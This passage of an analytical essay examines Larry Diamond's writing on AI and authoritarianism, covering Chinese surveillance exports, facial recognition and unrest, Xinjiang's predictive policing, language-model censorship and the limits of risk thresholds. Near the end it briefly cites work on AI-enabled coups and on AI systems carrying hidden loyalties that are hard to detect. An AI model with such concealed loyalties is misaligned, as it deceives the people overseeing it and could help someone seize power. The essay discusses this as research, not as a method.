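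How importing countries use the equipment depends largely on their own politics. Christopher Walker of NED told the Hoover audience that Venezuela's ruling party had turned a digital identity system from China into a powerful instrument of dictatorship. In Belgrade, activists mapped the city's Chinese cameras and made them a public issue, and in October 2026 Serbian voters defeated the president, Aleksandar Vučić, after fourteen years. The Philippines stopped one Chinese "smart city" project after an opposition senator objected in parliament, and the army blocked another. Local institutions provided the restraint in both Philippine cases, so the loss of American leverage that Diamond fears may matter less there than in countries where no domestic institution can refuse such projects.

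China also tries to change the technical rules. Mok described a long effort to move decisions about internet standards from open engineering bodies, where anyone can take part, to United Nations agencies, where governments decide and China can call on friendly governments. One failed proposal, New IP, would have given states more central control over the internet. In his Berlin speech, *Reversing the Authoritarian Wave*, Diamond (2025) urged democracies not to let authoritarian states capture "the rules that govern the flows of data and information". He otherwise said little about technology. He mentioned "technological tools" once, among the things that populist leaders borrow from Russia and China, and gave far more time to winning elections.

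### Phones, TikTok and primaries

Diamond's remedies since 2020 deal mainly with social media's effects on democracies and hardly at all with surveillance. In a 2025 interview for the Hoover Institution, Chris Herhalt asked him how to limit the platforms' polarising effect. Diamond answered that no child should have a social media account, or a smartphone with access to search, until at least 16. He blamed phones for students who don't want to read and for a generation that cannot talk calmly across political differences. He said adults needed to behave better too.

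Diamond offered this as a conviction and cited no study of how an age limit would affect politics. The limit would also take years to affect the electorate. Unless parents alone enforce it, platforms would have to check users' ages, which would make it harder to stay anonymous online. Diamond had counted China's demand for real names among its methods of control, so he has some reason to care how a democracy would check ages.

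Diamond told Ge that the United States should ban TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app, if it "isn't sold and radically transformed". He regards it as a propaganda tool that works too gradually for people to notice, and he thought Taiwan should ban it too. A sale alone would not satisfy him, presumably because a new owner could keep the same system for selecting videos. In April, Mok had pointed to a practical difficulty with a ban. When one seemed close, many young Americans moved in protest to Xiaohongshu, which is also Chinese.

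Diamond still wanted ranked-choice voting, as he had in *Ill Winds*, and he was now "adamantly and passionately" in favour of abolishing partisan primaries. In a partisan primary, only a party's own supporters choose its candidate, so a politician who compromises with the other side risks losing the nomination. Neither reform concerns AI directly, but Diamond reasons that, whatever people see on their phones, politicians who need votes from both camps gain less by inflaming one of them.

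### Asking the public about AI

He also told Herhalt that "our Deliberative Democracy Lab" at Stanford was bringing people together to discuss policy, including what to do about artificial intelligence. The lab uses deliberative polling, the method used at the 2019 Dallas meeting.

The lab ran one such poll on AI chatbots with Meta, the owner of Facebook, and the Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy. Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology* describes the design. The organisers recruited 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States and divided them into 166 small groups that met by video. Software moderated the discussions, and panels of experts who disagreed with one another answered the participants' questions. Participants considered, for example, whether a chatbot should use someone's past conversations or online activity, whether it should seem human, and whether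 users should be free to have romantic relationships with it. A control group in each country let the researchers distinguish the effect of deliberation from the effects of other events during the same period.

Participants viewed AI's impact more favourably afterwards, especially those who had known little about it before. The views of people who used AI and people who didn't also moved closer together. The announcement gives the direction of these changes but not their size. Meta makes chatbots and helped to run the event, which is a reason to check the briefing material closely. Still, the control groups and competing experts make the exercise more credible than an ordinary company survey.

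In another deliberative poll, closer to Diamond's worries about the state, participants considered whether governments should use AI to decide where refugees settle, which unemployed people enter a welfare-to-work programme, and who gets parole. They too became more supportive after learning about the cases. This is slightly awkward for anyone who hopes public deliberation will make citizens warier of algorithms in government. Perhaps people in a democracy are right to be less afraid of them, since they can appeal against a decision or vote out the government that made it.

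Diamond's part in this work is modest. He publicly advocates deliberation about AI, used to direct the Stanford centre that houses the lab, and helped to convene the Dallas meeting. But Stanford CDDRL does not list him among the nine contributors to the chatbot report or the five authors credited on the study on government decisions. James Fishkin, who directs the lab, and Alice Siu, its associate director, worked on both.

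### Backsliding at home, and the autumn of 2026

By 2025 Diamond was accusing Trump of an "authoritarian project", and Ge asked him how the United States differed from China. Diamond said that Trump had authoritarian instincts, that Congress and the Supreme Court had done little to constrain him, and that media companies and law firms were giving in to intimidation. He compared this with Hungary, Turkey, Serbia, Venezuela and India, where elected leaders had weakened democracy from within. But he said the United States was "nothing like China", which he called a "full-on Leninist, neo-totalitarian regime". He also thought Xi was more threatening than Trump because Xi was more patient and had a coherent strategy.

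In his answer about Xi, Diamond also mentioned speculation that Xi was losing his grip on power, but he took no side and said he was not a China scholar. His description of the regime should therefore carry less weight than the work of specialists, who disagree among themselves, as the dispute over "totalitarianism" showed. The comparison holds up better, because he predicted that Trump's project would collapse during the current term, which could only happen in a country where the opposition can still win.

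In 2026, Diamond wrote mainly about elections. In *How to Secure American Democracy* (2026), published in January, he argued that any repair had to begin with a clear analysis of the causes. In *A New Day for Democracy* (2026), published in the *Journal of Democracy* in October, he wrote that 25 October might one day mark the beginning of the end of the democratic recession. That day, Vučić lost in Serbia, Lula da Silva defeated Flavio Bolsonaro in Brazil, and the Venezuelan opposition leader María Corina Machado returned to her country. Diamond credited the Serbian students' victory to careful organisation. Their movement had no visible leaders, but it found candidates for all 250 seats in parliament.

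Two weeks later Diamond (2026), in *Voters Repudiated MAGA—and Showed a Path to Realignment*, described the American midterm elections of 3 November, in which the Democrats gained some 40 House seats and took control of the Senate. Neither of these autumn essays is about AI. They credit the organising of students, candidates and voters, whereas "Liberation Technology" had praised Kenyans and Filipinos but given the credit to their phones.

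## Does AI make repression work? Research and objections up to 2026

Diamond's central claim, that AI lets rulers control people more completely, is hard to test because police buy surveillance where they expect trouble. A city with many cameras may therefore have more protests than its neighbours even if the cameras discourage people from protesting. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) used the weather to avoid this problem in *AI-tocracy*.

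### Facial recognition and local unrest

The economists collected 9,267 reports of protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 from GDELT, a database that extracts events from the world's news. They also searched almost three million government purchasing contracts and found 28,023 between Chinese makers of facial recognition and the police or other security bodies. One 2018 contract in Heilongjiang province was for a system to cover at least 30 million people. They compared prefectures, the level of government below a province, quarter by quarter.

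Police bought more facial recognition after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how widely figures usually vary, purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. A booming city might have both more protests and more money to spend, so the economists also looked only at unrest that the weather could explain. Weather can make it harder for crowds to gather or for police to reach them, and extreme weather can create grievances. An algorithm chose the combinations of 18 weather measures that best predicted unrest, accounting for whether people were also protesting elsewhere in China that day. With this method, the effect on purchases was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

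The weather also provides a way to test whether the technology works, because it doesn't depend on what equipment the local police own. Unrest usually increases when the weather favours it, but one standard deviation more police facial recognition reduced that effect by about a quarter. A comparable increase in both facial recognition and high-resolution cameras reduced it by at least half, while cameras alone made no detectable difference. AI that public hospitals, schools and banks had bought also made no detectable difference, so it is less likely that the police results merely reflect well-run places having both newer technology and less protest.

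This is the best statistical evidence for Diamond's warning. It also supports the idea that AI saves labour, because police forces hired fewer people in the year after buying facial recognition and gave a larger share of those recruits desk jobs. But an effect of a quarter is far from total control, and the basic estimate narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance, though it meets that standard once the economists allow for differences in population. Police AI was not distributed at random, as the weather was, so something else about the forces that bought it could explain part of the result. Beraja and colleagues say they do not attribute China's political stability mainly to AI.

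They also found that companies benefited from repression. In the two years after a company won its first police contract in a prefecture with recent unrest, it produced about 49 per cent more software, including products for shops and other private customers. It also became three times as likely to start exporting. These results suggest that the police helped to pay for both China's technological rise and its trade in surveillance, which Diamond treated as separate worries in his April 2025 talk.

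### Predictive policing in Xinjiang

Police can use facial recognition to identify the people in front of them and predictive policing to pick out people who have not yet done anything. *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* (Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues, 2026) describes how the authorities in Xinjiang combined biometric records, phone tracking and automated risk scores to monitor the Uyghurs.

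The best-documented part of this is a police system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform. Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered the system's phone app and reported in 2019 that it directed officers to investigate people for using too much electricity or avoiding their neighbours. The same year, the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published a secret bulletin covering one week of June 2017, in which the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious. Officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", meaning the camps, and put another 706 in criminal detention.

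Those numbers show that software helped select people for mass internment. They don't measure whether it could predict violence or dissent, and it probably couldn't, given what counted as suspicious. Diamond was right about how much power such a system gives officials, even if its predictions were worthless.

### Language models as censors

In 2010 Diamond thought people were writing too much for the state to read. In *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (2026), the Hong Kong activist Nathan Law tells a story that shows how far that has changed. In September 2025, microphones at a military parade in Beijing picked up Xi and Vladimir Putin discussing organ transplants and living to 150. A WeChat user sent a colleague a joke about Xi and "immortality". The joke stayed visible on the sender's computer but vanished from the phone, and the colleague never received it. A simple keyword filter could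 have blocked the message, but Weber noted that language models can go further.

ASPI's *The Party's AI* (2025), a report from an Australian think tank, describes the Chinese authorities using language models to automate censorship, extend surveillance and suppress dissent before it spreads. Its researchers also tested Chinese models on 200 images and found several layers of censorship, according to StratNews Global. In one case reported by Inter Press Service, an Alibaba model described a photograph of a protest over abuses in Xinjiang as "individuals in a public setting holding signs with incorrect statements". Readers may notice the gap left by a deleted post, but here the user gets a fluent false answer, which goes beyond the watching and scoring that Diamond and Mitchell described in 2018. Nobody has yet shown how many users believe such answers.

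However, repression makes censorship AI harder to train, because a model learns to recognise forbidden speech from examples, and frightened people write less of it or disguise it. Eddie Yang, a political scientist, tested this with Chinese censorship data and called the result the "digital dictator's dilemma". According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), the AI censored less accurately where there had been more censorship and repression before. Accuracy fell most during crises, when people say what they really think and the government most needs to catch them. More data did not easily fix the problem.

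Yang's experiment is several years old, and newer models have been trained on far more text, so the handicap may well have shrunk, but it has not gone away. Law reports that software does the first sorting and human censors still decide the ambiguous cases. Models are also weak in some of the languages that the state most wants to police. China's ethnic unity law, in force since the summer of 2026, requires platforms to remove content that undermines ethnic unity. Yet Lopez and Ottinger (2026) report in *AI and The Ethnic Unity Law* that commercial models still wrote hate speech in Kazakh and Mongolian on request. The state's own systems may be better, because Lopez found that official work on minority languages was not reaching the commercial models.

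### The threshold problem

Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, argue that better technology will not remove such errors. A program that searches for dangerous people estimates how risky each person is, and officials must decide how much risk is enough to act on. A lower threshold flags more harmless people as threats (false positives), while a higher one misses more real threats (false negatives).

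In an invented example, a city has 1,000,000 people, of whom 100 organise protests. With a low threshold, the system flags 99 per cent of the organisers and 1 per cent of everyone else. With a high threshold, it flags 60 per cent of the organisers and 0.1 per cent of everyone else.

| Invented example | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Organisers caught | 99 | 60 |
| Organisers missed | 1 | 40 |
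| Harmless people flagged | 9,999 | about 1,000 |
| Organisers among those flagged | about 1 in 102 | about 1 in 18 |

With the low threshold, the system classifies 99 per cent of the population correctly, but 99 per cent of the people it flags are harmless. There are 9,999 harmless residents for every organiser, so even a small error rate among them produces far more false flags than correct ones.

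Anastasopoulos and Lian write that no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic. That is too strong, because a better model can lower both of the error rates it depends on. If the invented system caught 90 per cent of organisers and wrongly flagged only 0.001 per cent of other people, it would produce 90 hits and about 10 false alarms. Their other two reasons are more convincing because they describe problems that more computing power doesn't solve. People who learn what gets them flagged leave their phones at home or change their vocabulary, so the model is always learning from outdated behaviour. Local officials also adjust the figures to please their superiors, hiding unrest when Beijing wants stability and inflating threats when it wants vigilance.

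A list full of innocent people can still be useful to the police. At the Chinese ratio of a decade ago, about one officer for every 700 people, the invented city would have about 1,430 officers, and the low threshold would give each of them seven names. They could visit everyone on the list within a week or two. If the system produced a new list of ten thousand every few days, though, they could not keep up and would have to raise the threshold or ignore the alerts.

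### China in 2022

According to Anastasopoulos and Lian, China swings between the two kinds of error, tightening control at sensitive moments and then loosening it abruptly. Their main example is the pandemic. A health app gave each person a green, yellow or red code, and a red code could confine them to their home. Some people got red codes by mistake and had no workable way to appeal. In Henan province in 2022, officials reportedly turned bank depositors' codes red to stop them travelling to a protest about their frozen savings. That November, people in several cities protested against the lockdowns, many holding up blank sheets of paper, which gave the censors no forbidden words to filter. On 7 December the government dropped most of the restrictions.

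The episode is a poor illustration of the threshold problem. The codes were supposed to measure the risk of infection, not disloyalty, and officials in Henan abused the system deliberately. Beijing also had economic reasons to end the lockdowns. It tightened political control as it loosened the health rules, detaining or pressuring some of the protesters and suppressing public discussion of the protests.

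But the protests do count against the idea that surveillance silences people. Tools for identifying individuals are of limited help when crowds in many cities act on a shared grievance at once. Carrozza and colleagues add that the China Dissent Monitor has recorded a continuing rise in protests even as digital control has deepened. The rise is compatible with *AI-tocracy*, whose data end in 2020, because there might have been even more protest without the technology. It is harder to reconcile with Mitchell and Diamond's account of people censoring themselves in advance.

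### When false alarms are cheap

The threshold argument depends on false alarms hurting the government that causes them. In a democracy, police who detained 9,999 innocent people to catch 99 organisers would face lawsuits and a hostile press, and ministers would probably be replaced. In Xinjiang, officials sent nearly two thirds of the people on one week's list to the camps, and the Communist Party suffered few consequences at home. If officials already suspect a whole people, they hardly regard detaining its innocent members as a mistake.

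Who suffers the false alarms therefore matters as much as how many there are. The government probably gave way on the lockdowns partly because they affected almost everyone, including the urban middle class, whereas the camps affected a minority with little influence in Beijing. The threshold problem seems to limit repression of a whole population much more than repression of a group that the majority ignores.

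Surveillance can also deter people through fear even when it is inaccurate. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept this and call it the "panopticon bluff", after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which inmates never know whether the guard is looking. Mitchell and Diamond's 2018 argument was mainly about this kind of fear, so the threshold objection weakens it less than it weakens claims about prediction. Mitchell and Diamond's examples of a jaywalker and a person holding up a protest sign also involved identification, which Anastasopoulos and Lian agree AI does well when the person's picture is already on file.

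Frightened people obey only if obeying keeps them safer. Someone who expects the system to flag them whatever they do has less to lose by protesting. People may also stop believing the system works once they have seen it fail. Meanwhile, the government mistakes their silence for consent.

After the protests of 2022, Iran's government installed AI cameras to detect women who were not covering their hair, but many women went on defying the rule. In January 2026 millions of people demonstrated in all 31 provinces. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that the government survived by shooting protesters, and that the dead may number more than thirty thousand. Diamond's 2019 contrast between quiet digital control and the mass terror of Stalin and Mao does not fit this case, because the government went back to killing people when the cameras failed to frighten them enough. Lian (2026) argues in *Authoritarian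 AI's Last-Mile Problem* that a ruler who can detect dissent still needs people to carry out the violence, and that they can refuse.

### Resistance with the same tools

Feldstein, who predicted in 2019 that other governments would copy AI repression, now thinks they have. In *The Disruptive Politics of AI*, Feldstein and Joshi (2026) report that the number of countries with above-average digital repression rose from 86 in 2021 to 91 in 2025, and the average score rose from 0.12 to 0.16. They attribute much of the increase to AI, which lets security forces search messages, bank records and location data faster than people can, at a price poorer states can now afford. This supports Diamond's fear that these methods would spread beyond China. But the figures cover censorship, internet shutdowns and disinformation as well as surveillance, so it is unclear from them how much of the rise is due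 to AI.

Feldstein and Joshi also argue that the same technologies help people organise and expose corruption. In Hungary, new channels outside state-controlled media helped voters remove a powerful incumbent, and in Nepal and Bangladesh young protesters with smartphones forced their leaders from office. These examples support the hopes Diamond expressed in 2010 and correct the one-sided picture in his later warnings. But they mostly involve phones and social media, and give little evidence that AI itself helps protesters as much as it helps the police.

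China's rulers seem to worry that AI could threaten their rule. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published a list of six major AI risks, the first of which was that AI was "directly threatening our political security". Martin (2026) reports in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* that Chen complained that hostile forces were using generative AI to spread political rumours cheaply. A security minister has an interest in finding threats, and "rumours" in such a text can include true reports. Still, the complaint is a reminder that the government's critics can also use AI to produce text cheaply.

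### Watching the officials

Diamond's writing on digital control is mostly about citizens. Several works from the autumn of 2026 deal instead with the officials who are supposed to control them. In *The Future of China's Internal Security Apparatus*, a report for the research institute RAND, Rinaldi and Mei (2026) argue that Xi has centralised authority over internal security without unifying the fragmented bureaucracy beneath him. They argue that the party is using AI to work around this fragmentation, and may create new vulnerabilities by doing so.

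The political scientist Seva Gunitsky and the security expert Bruce Schneier argue that AI offers dictators two ways out of an old problem. Dictators need capable subordinates, but a capable general or police chief is also best placed to overthrow them, so they often appoint loyal mediocrities and govern badly as a result. In *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, Gunitsky (2026) summarises the two options as watching subordinates more closely or doing without them.

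China has tried using AI to monitor its officials. A system called Zero Trust compared records from more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. Local governments began to withdraw it in 2019 under pressure from officials. Replacing people with AI is still mostly a plan. The head of the Russian broadcaster RT has said that some of its presenters do not exist, and that they need no salary and cannot be arrested. Russia's digital minister has said that AI could replace half the country's officials, and the United Arab Emirates wants AI agents to take over half of its federal government's operations within two years.

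Gunitsky and Schneier think this would leave a dictator dependent on the few engineers who run the machines, whom they call "digital praetorians" after the Roman guards who installed and deposed emperors. During a revolt, an engineer who had made a deal with the rebels could delay an alert by a few hours or make a recognition system fail, and the ruler might not notice. Many governments would also have to rent their AI from abroad. In June 2026 an American export order barred all foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two most advanced models, and the company switched them off for everyone until the government lifted the controls on 30 June.

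The argument depends on AI continuing to need those engineers. One prominent researcher told Gunitsky that it soon would not. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar had already warned in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that leaders could make an AI workforce loyal only to themselves, but also that AI systems could have secret loyalties that are hard to detect. A ruler who no longer needed the engineers would still have to trust whoever trained the system. These are forecasts, but the withdrawal of Zero Trust has already happened, and it suggests that officials can still defeat a system that threatens them.

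Those officials were protecting themselves, but civil servants can also protect the public by delaying, leaking or refusing to cooperate with an abuse of power. Nagawa (2026) points out in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?* that they can do this only because politicians cannot see everything they do. AI tools can now merge and search staff records once kept in separate systems, so a leader can identify and punish supposedly disloyal officials in large numbers. Nagawa draws on cases from democracies as well as dictatorships, and wants new legal protection for civil servants. She is a postdoctoral scholar at the Stanford centre that Diamond used to direct.

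Nagawa's argument extends Diamond's warning to the countries he has written about most since 2019. If she is right, AI could speed up several of the twelve steps in *Ill Winds* at once, not only control of the internet, and it could do so without street cameras.
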